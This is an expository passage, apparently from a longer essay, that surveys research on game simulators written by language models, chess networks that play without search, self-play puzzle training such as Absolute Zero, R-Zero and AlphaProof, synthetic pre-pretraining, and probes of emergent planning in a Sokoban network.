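Suppose training a program takes a million units of computing, and the program uses 150 units on each move. Training it ten times as long would take nine million more units, but the program could then play equally well with 10 units per move. At 140 fewer units per move, the extra training would reduce total computing after about 64,000 moves, or 1,600 games of 40 moves. An agent should therefore rely on search during play if it expects to play only one game, and train longer if it expects to play thousands.

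The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected a little computing during play to replace much more computing during training. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's judgement across all the positions it might meet. The figure comes from one game and one family of programs. If something similar holds elsewhere, Demski's prediction should apply most strongly to agents that face many related decisions.

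### A simulator written from the rules

People had programmed the rules of chess into AlphaZero. The woman on the train got them from a friend's explanation, and the experiment closest to her situation also starts from rules in ordinary language. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built an agent around a code world model, which is a program, written by a language model, that simulates a game. The agent works as follows:

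1. It plays five games with random moves and records the positions, legal moves and rewards.
2. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and these records, and writes a simulator of the game.
3. The system replays the recorded games in the simulator. Wherever the simulator disagrees with the records, the language model gets the error message and repairs the code. This goes on until everything matches or the model has used up about 500 attempts.
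4. If players can't see everything, the model also writes a function that guesses the hidden part from what the agent has seen.
5. In real games, a search program runs 1,000 simulations inside the simulator before each move.

The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which was given the same rules and the same five games but chose its moves directly. The agent and Gemini played ten games, four of which the team had invented so that they couldn't be in the language model's training data. The table gives the agent's results in 100 matches moving first and 100 moving second. "Forfeits" counts the matches that Gemini lost by making an illegal move or none at all.

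| Game | New | Hidden information | Moving first | Moving second | Gemini's forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | no | no | 5% won, 95% drawn | 100% drawn | 0 and 0 |
| Connect Four | no | no | 100% won | 100% won | 2 and 1 |
| Backgammon | no | no | 100% won | 100% won | 100 and 100 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | yes | no | 89% won | 93% won | 0 and 0 |
| Generalised chess | yes | no | 100% won | 100% won | 92 and 97 |
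| Quadranto | yes | yes | 91% won | 75% won | 16 and 0 |
| Hand of war | yes | yes | 35% won, 56% lost | 33% won, 62% lost | 16 and 0 |
| Leduc poker | no | yes | average payoff −0.03 | average payoff +1.55 | 0 and 0 |
| Bargaining | no | yes | 8.90 to Gemini's 3.31 | 8.80 to Gemini's 4.73 | 0 and 1 |
| Gin rummy | no | yes | average payoff +121 | average payoff +123 | 99 and 100 |

The agent beat or matched Gemini in every game except Hand of war, but some of these wins are less impressive because Gemini forfeited matches. The players had to work out for themselves which moves were legal, so a forfeit shows that Gemini failed to apply the rules, not that it played badly. In gin rummy, the agent was no better at applying the rules. Its simulator got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong even after 500 attempts, and the agent forfeited 94% of its matches against an opponent with the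 true rules. The fairest comparisons are Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe, where Gemini almost always made legal moves and still lost about 90% of its matches or more.

The agent's knowledge of the rules came from physical samples: the written rules, the five games, and the enormous amount of text from which Gemini learned to read and program. Its skill came from computation, mostly in the form of search. It works out every move from scratch, so it does not get stronger as it plays more matches.

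The agent did learn something from its calculations in two of the games, generalised tic-tac-toe and bargaining. The language model wrote several rules of thumb for judging positions, and the agent compared them in a simulated tournament before it had played a real match. The winning rules improved its play in these two games. This closely resembles Demski's description of an agent that tests its ways of thinking on imagined cases.

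Lehrach and colleagues also trained a small network inside the simulator for ten million moves, then had it play without search. In Connect Four it beat Gemini in 92% of matches when it moved first but in only 2% when it moved second, and it lost every match to the agent that searched. The network had been trained only against an opponent that moved at random. Random games were also a poor guide in the counter game.

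### A perfect simulator that loses

Step 3 treats the recorded games as a test. Aguilar Martín (2026) asked in *When a Verified World Model Still Losses* whether a simulator that passes such a test is good enough to play with. It was good enough in small games with complete rules. He checked a simulator of tic-tac-toe on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a search. He then looked for a rule that random players rarely trigger but good players often do.

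Aguilar Martín found one by changing a miniature chess game from Lehrach's set, played on a 5×5 board. Under his extra rule, if neither side has captured the other's general after 100 moves, the side with more material wins instead of the game being a draw. The rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. He estimates that it decides about half of the games between competent programs. That may be too high, since only 27.5% of such games reached the move limit in another of his measurements.

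He measured the effect of lacking the rule by matching two hand-written programs that searched equally hard, only one of which had the rule. Over 2,400 games, the program without the rule scored 0.404 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. When both programs had the rule, the corresponding score was 0.495. Lacking the rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091 points per game (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117), yet the program without it was right about at least 98% of the positions its search visited.

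Simulators written by a language model did worse. Aguilar Martín gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini the rules without the extra one and had it write 20 simulators. Nine predicted their sample games perfectly, and these scored 0.345. The missing rule had never decided a game in any of those nine samples.

This suggests a formula for the risk. If a random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, then *N* independent games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. The expected loss per game from a rule that slips through the test is

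play cost × (1 − *r*)^*N*.

With a loss in play of 0.091 points per game and a rarity of 2.5%, the expected loss after a test of 20 games is 0.091 × 0.975²⁰, or about 0.055 points per game. After a test of 200 games, it is 0.091 × 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.0006.

| Random games in the test | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Expected loss per game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 0.080 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
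| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

Rarer rules need much longer tests. If the rule came up in one random game in a thousand, a test of 200 games would still miss it 82% of the time.

The formula counts only faults that the test misses. It assumes that the language model will repair the simulator once the rule appears in the sample, but Aguilar Martín found that it didn't. He gave two sizes of GPT-5.4 up to 54 real examples of the rule at work and 12 rounds of repairs. Their simulators still lacked the rule and got 4% of the test transitions wrong. When he stated the rule in words, the smaller model programmed it correctly on the first attempt. These models were translating rules into code rather than inferring them from experience, though later models may do better.

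A result in Lehrach's tables may be another case of the same problem. The backgammon simulators predicted 99.93% of transitions correctly in tests, but the agent that relied on them won only 8% of matches moving first and 7% moving second against an agent that searched with the true rules. This seems to conflict with the team's remark that neither agent clearly won in any of the games with open information. The few mispredicted transitions may have been important, but the tables don't rule out another cause.

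### Prediction as a proxy task

Demski's argument relies on prediction being a good proxy task, meaning that ways of thinking that predict well also tend to earn reward. In the miniature chess game, the simulators predicted perfectly but still lost, because the cases came from random games, which almost never reach the positions that decide games between good players.

Aguilar Martín proves that an agent's expected loss from a faulty simulator can't exceed the probability that its search uses the faulty part at least once during a game. If the search uses that part in one game in a hundred, the agent loses at most 0.01 points per game on average. Accurate predictions therefore do protect an agent's results, provided that somebody checks them in the positions its search reaches.

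One well-chosen game can expose more errors in a simulator than thousands of random ones. In Beacon, a small game with hidden information that Aguilar Martín designed, a faulty simulator passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, and the agent that used it lost every match. He then replaced one of those games with one played by a competent program, and the test found four errors. But the competent program already knew the correct rules, so an agent on its own would need a good opponent or some other source of correction.

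Imagining more games would not have helped the agents that lacked the rule about material, because every imagined game that reached the move limit ended in a draw. In the same way, the woman's imagined games would repeat any mistake in her friend's explanation.

In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) supplement random games with about five test scenarios per game, which a strong language model writes after reading the rules. The scenarios include special cases such as draws at a move limit. They should catch a simulator that omits a stated rule, even a rare one, but not one that omits a rule missing from the description. Training with these tests made a small language model better at writing simulators, though it still struggled with games that have hidden information.

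### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that seems to count against the need for calculation, because it plays strong chess without looking ahead and never practised against itself. They had Stockfish judge every legal move in every position from ten million games that people had played on the website Lichess, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The network, which has 270 million adjustable numbers, learned to predict these judgements. It plays by rating each legal move and choosing the highest-rated one.

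The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 at fast chess against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Its developers suggest that people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs.

The network solved 95% of the puzzles, although only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it did not simply memorise answers as Block's imaginary machine would. It compressed its training data well enough to judge new positions. But that data came from Stockfish's calculations, which produced 15.3 billion judgements and would take a single copy of the program about 24 years.

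The network also does some calculation when it plays. It evaluates about 30 legal moves per position, and each evaluation passes through 16 layers of processing. Ruoss's team compared smaller networks that were equal in size but had different numbers of layers. Those with two or four layers solved 40% to 55% of the puzzles, and those with eight or more solved about 80%. Processing in several successive steps therefore seems to matter, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks.

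The network also gets some help from search in winning positions. When several moves looked winning, it tended to switch between plans without finishing the game, so Ruoss's team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five seemed almost certain to win.

The network's developers say that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a player much better than that teacher. In their tournament, the version of Stockfish that had judged the moves could expect to score about 91% of the points against the network. AlphaZero had no teacher and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. An agent that enters a game nobody has analysed has no teacher either.

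### Language models at the board

A language model can program the rules of a game correctly and still play badly because it doesn't do the necessary calculation. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini write a simulator of Connect Four, and the first version was correct on every sampled move. He then had a search program that used this simulator play 30 games against the same model, which chose its moves directly. The model made no illegal moves but lost 29 of the games.

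Chess is a less clean test, because language models were trained on a vast number of games and comments on them. The models have also improved quickly at chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the opponent in Lehrach's experiment, solved 52% of puzzles with a checkmate along the back row and 36% of those that required a defensive move. Gemini 3 Pro solved 92% and 68%, so Lehrach's experiment might have a different result with a newer opponent.

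Full games are harder. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten leading models from February 2026 play chess against each other. The weaker ones made more illegal moves as the games went on, and all of them favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. We would expect this if they relied partly on remembered games, since opening positions recur constantly and later ones hardly ever do.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2,071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Lichess scale for fast games. The median grandmaster is rated 2,730 on that scale and could expect to score about 95% of the points against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

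They also trained a much smaller language model, QUEEN, using a version of AlphaZero's method that works in words. In each round, the model names three promising moves in each of several hundred thousand positions. It analyses the position after each move and combines the results into an explanation of which move is best and why the others are worse. The model then learns to produce that explanation directly, so it starts the next round with better initial judgments. After seven rounds, its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697.

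This looks like learning from computations in ordinary language, and it made a small model outperform much larger ones. But Stockfish checked the moves QUEEN proposed, and QUEEN reads each position through one of Leela's chess networks, which plays at close to a superhuman level without search. Some of the gain may have come from learning to put into words what that network already contained. Bhaskar and colleagues could separate the two effects by training QUEEN for just as long on explanations that involve no looking ahead.

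## Experiments in which systems train on puzzles they make up

AlphaZero practised chess and became better at chess. Demski hopes that the puzzles his agent makes up will strengthen the reasoning it uses elsewhere. Since 2025, researchers have tested this idea by training language models on puzzles the models wrote themselves and then evaluating them on different tasks.

### Programs as puzzles

In the best-known of these experiments, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model write short computer programs and answer questions about them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees part of the puzzle and works out the rest:

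- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce that output. Any input that works is correct.
- **Induction.** Given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes a program. The program must also give the right outputs for pairs that the model has not seen.

A Python interpreter, which runs Python programs, checks the answers, so nobody has to supply the correct ones. It also rejects proposed programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice.

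One of the model's programs computes the running totals of a list of numbers, looks for two that differ by a target amount, and returns the earlier one. The model had to find an input for which this program returns 1. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1. The running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2, so the program returns nothing. After three more failures, it tried the list 2, −1, 1 with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The third minus the second is 1, so the program returns the second, which is 1. The puzzle had been written with a different input, but this one was also correct.

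The model earns reward for proposing good puzzles as well as for solving them. It attempts each new puzzle several times. If a share *s* of the attempts succeed, the reward for proposing the puzzle is 1 − *s*, except that it is zero if all or none succeed. With eight attempts, the rewards would be as follows.

| Successful attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for proposing | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

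The most valuable puzzles are therefore the hardest ones that the model can still sometimes solve. Before writing a puzzle, the model receives a few of its earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

### From programs to mathematics

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on six sets of math problems, many of them from competitions. They mainly used versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The "coder" versions had extra training on programs. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

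| Starting model | Mathematics score before | After | Gain in the average of mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 coder, 3 billion | 18.8% | 26.5% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 7 billion | 23.9% | 39.1% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 coder, 14 billion | 20.2% | 43.0% | 13.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 general, 7 billion | 27.5% | 38.4% | 7.0 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.4% | 6.8% | 3.2 points |

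The two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics from training on puzzles about programs. Some of the test sets are small, so gains on them could be luck. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, the coder model went from two correct answers out of 30 to six. But it also rose from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of 500 problems, which is much harder to explain by luck.

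Another team had trained the general 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 curated mathematics problems, and it scored 38.5%. The model that practised on its own programs did as well without any of those problems.

These models had already learned from an enormous amount of text, including mathematics and code. "Zero data", in the paper's subtitle, means they got no further examples from people. Practice may have taught them to use knowledge they already had. Alibaba's version of the general model, which it had trained to follow instructions, scored 37.0%, close to the 38.4% the model reached by practising on its puzzles. So part of the gain may be the ordinary improvement a raw language model makes when it learns to answer questions properly.

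The same point affects a comparison that Zhao and colleagues emphasise. They report that six models trained on curated programming tasks gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Four of the six started from the instruction-following version, which had less room to improve. The two that started from the raw coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Those gains are still far below the 15.2 points from self-made puzzles, so the puzzles seem to have been better practice for mathematics than the curated tasks.

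Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using the general 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 32.0% in mathematics when trained on deduction puzzles alone, 33.3% with abduction puzzles added, and 38.4% with induction puzzles added as well. That last score fell to 33.1% when the model was no longer shown its earlier puzzles before writing new ones, and to 36.0% when it got no training in proposing puzzles. Variety in the puzzles seems to have mattered more than skill at choosing the right difficulty.

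### One attempt and many attempts

A model can score higher after training because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. To distinguish the two, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) gave the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter coder models many attempts at each problem, before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The trained models did better with few attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the untrained models caught up and moved slightly ahead, though that lead was not statistically significant.

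Suppose an untrained model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts and training raises this to 40%. On a single attempt, the trained model is eight times as likely to succeed. But over 100 attempts, the untrained model has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, so the difference almost disappears. If training had enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, the difference would have remained over 100 attempts.

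Chae and colleagues conclude that the method mostly makes a model favour good solutions that it could already produce. They also argue formally that this kind of training can't lead to a solution to which the original model gave zero probability. This limit rules out few solutions, because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some probability, however tiny.

Their result also doesn't show that the models learned nothing of value. In the counter game, a player who picks her first move at random gets it right one time in three. Given ten attempts, she would find the right move at least once 98% of the time, so a test that allows ten attempts would hardly distinguish her from someone who had worked out the whole game. But a real game allows only one first move. Demski wanted imagined practice to help an agent get things right on the first try, and the trained models did improve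 at that. The result does count against the more ambitious hope that a model could use its own puzzles to learn to solve problems far beyond its original ability.

Chae and colleagues found that the puzzles grew harder during training. When they gave the highest reward to puzzles that the model solved half the time, final accuracy fell by 2%.

### Puzzles that repeat the model's mistakes

Running a program shows what it does, but not whether it does what someone asked for. To study this difference, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to make specific mistakes in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* The model was trained to read "at most 5" as "less than 5", and to count "the *k*-th smallest" from zero, so that it took "the second smallest" to mean the third smallest.

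The model then wrote puzzles, each with a one-sentence question, a program to answer it and some numbers. It attempted each puzzle eight times, given only the question and the numbers. If one to seven of its answers matched the answer key, it trained on some of the matching answers. Chauhan and colleagues discarded the other puzzles.

Take the question "How many prices are at most 5?" with the prices 3, 5 and 8. The right answer is 2, and the planted misreading gives 1. A puzzle has to pass three gates before it can directly correct the model:

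1. **Generation.** The model has to write a puzzle on which the misreading gives a wrong answer. With the prices 3, 6 and 8, both readings give 1, so there is nothing to correct.
2. **Key.** The answer key has to be right. If the model's own program counts only the prices below 5, it prints 1, and the key contains the same mistake.
3. **Passage.** The model has to give the right answer at least once in its eight attempts, because it learns only from attempts that match the key.

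Chauhan and colleagues tested the second gate by changing the source of the answer key. The table shows how often the model interpreted "at most" correctly in four pairs of runs that began with 3% to 5% correct.

| Source of the answer key | Correct after three rounds |
|---|---|
| The model's own program | 0% to 3% |
| A program written by the model as it was before the mistake | 23% to 58% |

The model's own program contained the misreading in all 1,302 puzzles that Chauhan and colleagues checked. With the independent key, one run reached 88% after six rounds. But the researchers knew that the earlier model did not share the planted mistake, and they describe their result as an upper limit. Someone who doesn't know which mistakes a model makes can't be sure of choosing an independent helper that avoids them.

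The planted mistake about "the *k*-th smallest" shows how the third gate can block a correction even when the key is right. The model made this mistake in 99% to 100% of its attempts. If the right answer comes up in 1% of attempts, a set of eight attempts will include it only about 8% of the time. In one run, the independent key was right for 395 of 428 such puzzles in the first round, but only one puzzle passed. After six rounds, the model still made the mistake 96% of the time. Absolute Zero has the same weakness, since the proposer gets no reward for a puzzle that the model never solves.

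The interpreter did correct mistakes about Python itself. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, because it rounds such ties to the nearest even number. The untrained model usually answered 55, and it made this kind of mistake about 61% of the time. Three rounds of practice reduced that to 4%. The interpreter's output is correct by definition for questions about what Python does. Absolute Zero's deduction and abduction puzzles are also about what a program does, so the interpreter can reliably check the answers.

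Correcting one mistake sometimes introduced another. As the model learned to count prices equal to the limit, it also began to count the next price above the limit when the limit was missing from the list. With a limit of 16, for example, one answer included a price of 17. In the run that reached 88%, the share of answers too high on lists missing the limit rose from 7% to 46%.

The training puzzles could hardly have exposed this new mistake, because only four of the 10,924 puzzles about "at most" had a list that left out the limit. When Chauhan and colleagues asked the altered model for such lists, it wrote none in 2,061 checkable attempts. It often changed the question instead, for example by adding that the limit did not count. Given the same request, the original model left out the limit in 27% of cases. Similarly, a person who practises only on positions with a pawn to capture might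 form a rule that fails when there is no pawn to capture.

Chauhan and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the one-sided puzzles caused the new mistake. Some of the answers the model trained on had the right number but faulty reasoning, and these may also have contributed.

### Puzzles that become more alike

Zhao and colleagues found that variety helped, but when a model writes puzzles over many rounds, they tend to become less varied. Much of the evidence for this comes from R-Zero, a 2025 system in which one copy of a language model writes mathematics questions and another answers them. R-Zero has no interpreter to check answers, so it treats the most common answer as correct. It favors questions whose answers vary, because variation suggests that a question is difficult.

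In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had another language model judge whether R-Zero's new questions repeated old ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over successive rounds. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but only within a single batch. It therefore misses repeats from earlier rounds and questions with a different story but the same solution steps. For instance, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can become one about vehicles and wheels.

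R-Zero also made up more invalid questions as training went on. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of its first five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol check them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Among the fifth-round questions that R-Zero selected for training, only about 28% were valid. A question with contradictory conditions leads the system to give conflicting answers, so R-Zero can wrongly classify it as hard. Three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample of the selected questions.

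To test whether the invalid questions did any harm, the same team trained two copies of a model, each on a set of 1,273 questions. The sets were the same except that one contained 507 invalid questions and the other contained repaired versions of them. The copy trained on the repaired questions averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics collections, and the copy trained on the invalid ones averaged 46.5%.

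Over ten rounds of R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model's score first rose from 46.2% to 49.1%, then fell steadily to 11.6 points below where it had started. With a version of R-Zero that rejected invalid and repetitive questions, the model was still improving in the tenth round and finished 5.8 points above its starting score.

Other teams have also slowed or prevented the decline:

- Li, He and colleagues kept a record of all earlier questions and compared the programs that would solve them, so a change of story no longer disguised a repeat. Their model improved for five rounds, by which time R-Zero had lost almost all its gains.
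- Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, divided about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups and gave extra reward for questions that belonged to neglected groups. His system did better than five others on six of seven collections.

Most of these remedies rely on outside help. Mishra's groups come from an existing set of problems, and Li, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol's judgments to teach their model to recognize invalid questions. These systems write their own questions, as Gallagher would want, but so far they have needed some guidance about which questions are worth asking.

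Stronger models also produce requests with little variety when they have no examples to work from. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples. They then measured how many distinct kinds of request each collection effectively contained. GPT-5.5's requests scored about 11, while a reference set of only 175 examples scored 20. Using such a set as a starting point raised the score of the generated requests to 29. In a separate experiment on repeated self-training, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3% to 50.6% in three rounds and gained little or nothing after that.

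An interpreter doesn't prevent the narrowing either. In one run by Chauhan and colleagues in which Python supplied the correct answers, the number of puzzles that exposed the rounding mistake fell from 60 in the first round to 20 in the third.

### Practising for a single hard problem

A system with a specific problem to solve can make up puzzles similar to it instead of trying to cover all of mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does this when it can't otherwise solve a problem.

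*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero, with proofs in place of games. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. A proof that passes is correct, so mistakes in an answer key are no longer a danger, although someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly.

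AlphaProof starts with a lot of preparation. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), its network has 3 billion parameters and first trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then learned from 300,000 examples of proof steps and practised on 80 million formal statements. Another model had produced these statements by translating about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several ways.

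When this isn't enough, AlphaProof trains again for the problem at hand. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. AlphaProof generates a large set of variants of the problem.
2. It tries to prove the variants and the original.
3. It learns from these attempts as it did in its main training, but now works only on this one set of problems.

The counter game shows why variants can help. A player who can't see how to win from a pile of 2,101 when players take one, two or three counters might first study a game in which they take only one or two. The losing piles are 3, 6, 9 and so on, because the opponent can always answer one counter with two and two with one. She can then solve the original game the same way, by making each pair of turns remove a fixed number.

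At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) reported the combined result as silver-medal level.

Demski left open how an agent can tell which imagined cases are relevant. AlphaProof offers a partial answer by starting with the real case and changing it. This works only when the agent already has the real case and enough time to practise. AlphaProof may generate millions of variants for one problem, whereas the woman on the train was preparing for games whose positions she couldn't foresee.

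We also can't tell from the Olympiad results how much the variants contributed. There were only three problems, and training on variants takes computing time that AlphaProof could otherwise spend searching for a proof of the original. A fair test would give the same computing time to training on variants and to searching directly. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

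Formal deduction matters more in AlphaProof than in the other experiments, because the proof checker determines which attempts succeed. But AlphaProof gets better at finding proofs by learning from computations, specifically from which of its attempts worked.

### Training on abstract computations before text

Absolute Zero and AlphaProof both start with networks already trained on a lot of text. Some researchers instead train networks on computations before any text, hoping the networks will then need less of it. This stage is called pre-pretraining because "pretraining" already refers to a language model's main training on text.

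*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. A network can't learn anything from coin tosses, but if we feed them into a randomly chosen program, the output may contain patterns. Under carefully controlled conditions, repeatedly feeding the output into another random program makes the data richer, bringing them closer to a mixture of everything that programs can produce, in which the outputs of short programs are the most common. Text and other real data also contain patterns, and a network that has seen many artificial ones might notice them faster.

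*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by training language models to predict how a grid of cells develops. A small random network determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. Lee and colleagues kept only grids that were hard to compress, which removed those that quickly settled into a simple pattern. After 164 million tokens of grid data, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters became up to 6% better at predicting text and learned up to 1.6 times as fast. The grids were more useful as a first stage of training than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

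Other teams have measured how much real data such practice can save:

- Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used data from simple algorithms and artificial languages, amounting to 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data. Their models then needed only 55% as much ordinary text to predict it equally well, 67% as much code and 86% as much informal mathematics.
- Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on as many as 100 billion tokens. At 3 billion parameters, the practice saved at least 21 billion tokens. Earlier researchers thought that such models learned something like grammar from artificial languages, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent evidence for this.

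These savings are large, but they depend on which models are compared. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee's experiments and found a 5.4% improvement. They then started the network's word representations from smaller random numbers. This change alone improved the model that had never seen a cellular automaton by 9.0%, and the other model's advantage disappeared. According to Stern and colleagues, Yamaguchi's team also kept these starting values fixed, so some of its savings might shrink in the same way.

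The results can also vary by chance. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs of each experiment with identical settings. In the least stable cases, some runs led to a saving and others to a loss. For English, small models usually gained.

Stern and colleagues next asked when the practice is worthwhile. When it was added without reducing training on text, it helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, which is roughly the amount of language that people may learn from. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When total computing time was fixed, dividing it between the practice and text never did better than using all of it on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, rereading them helped more than training on automata or artificial languages.

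An agent with little experience and plenty of computing time can therefore go over its real experience again instead of inventing puzzles. A chess player, for example, could replay her few real games rather than imagine new ones. But this comparison covers only moderate repetition. The budget was 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, for models with 561 to 708 million parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, that is enough for two or three readings of the text. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four readings were almost as good as fresh text; beyond that, the benefit fell quickly. An agent that has already studied its experience many times might still gain from abstract practice.

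They also found a possible reason why the benefit fades. A network starts to lose its skill with the artificial data as soon as its training switches to text. Mixing a little of that data into every stage of training preserved the skill but did not clearly improve the model's predictions of text.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes an experiment that uses no text in training. Two networks start with random settings. One writes programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first earns reward for programs that push the second in the direction it has recently been improving. As training continues, the second gets steadily better at predicting real data it has never seen, and it can pick up some new tasks from a few examples. Unlike the gains of Absolute Zero, this improvement can't be explained by text the network had already read.

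Such a network can learn only very general things. For example, it could learn to notice that a sequence has started to repeat, which helps with text, code and records of chess games. It could not learn that Paris is in France, or that a knight in chess moves in an L shape, however much computation it trained on.

### How far the practice carries

AlphaProof's practice helps it with a problem that closely resembles the puzzles. Absolute Zero's practice transfers further, from programs to mathematics, but only in models already trained on a lot of mathematics. Practice on abstract computations transfers furthest, to text, but so far the advantage is small and is clearest when the network has little text to learn from.

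How much Absolute Zero helps is still uncertain. Li, He and colleagues tested it on the newer Qwen3 models and found that it raised average mathematics scores by only 3.8 points at 4 billion parameters and 3.5 points at 8 billion. The other team led by a Li tested the same untrained 4-billion model on the same seven collections and got a score 3.6 points higher than Li, He and colleagues did. Differences in how researchers run a test can therefore be about as large as the effect.

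Chauhan and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that Qwen models can improve even when their rewards don't depend on whether their answers are right. To measure what the puzzles themselves teach, one could train two copies of a model on the same self-made puzzles for the same length of time, marking one copy's answers with the interpreter and the other's at random. Only the difference between their later mathematics scores would come from seeing how the calculations turned out.

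## Observations of trained networks, AI mathematicians and people

Test scores don't show how a system arrives at its answers. Demski suspected that an agent that quickly learns a game like chess runs simulations internally, but he inferred this from behaviour alone. Researchers have since looked inside several trained networks, and psychologists have studied how people judge games they have never played.

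### A planner that nobody designed

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Good play depends on foreseeing where a push will lead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The network is model-free, here meaning that its designers gave it neither a simulator nor a search program. Its three layers process the board three times before each move, which allows it some calculation. Networks of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, and they solve more levels if an experimenter makes them wait before moving. This behaviour suggests planning, though a large stock of rules of thumb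 might also produce it.

Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions. A planning agent has to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its moves accordingly. They looked for such sequences inside the network as follows:

1. They let the agent play 3,000 levels. For every square at every step, they recorded the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. They could fill in these answers only after the level was over.
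2. Each layer of the network holds 32 numbers for each square. The team trained a probe to guess the recorded answer from those numbers. The probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, once for each of the five answers, and then picks the answer with the highest total.
3. They tested the probes on 1,000 further levels and compared them with probes that saw only the board.

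The probes that read the network's activations did far better. A probe with 160 weights can't solve Sokoban, so the network must already have computed where the boxes would go. Other probes predicted which squares the agent would step on and from which side.

When the team drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once while the network was processing the board, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

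Searching from both the box and the target saves effort. Suppose a box can go in three directions at each step and the target is ten pushes away. A search from the box alone may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. Two searches that meet in the middle examine 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

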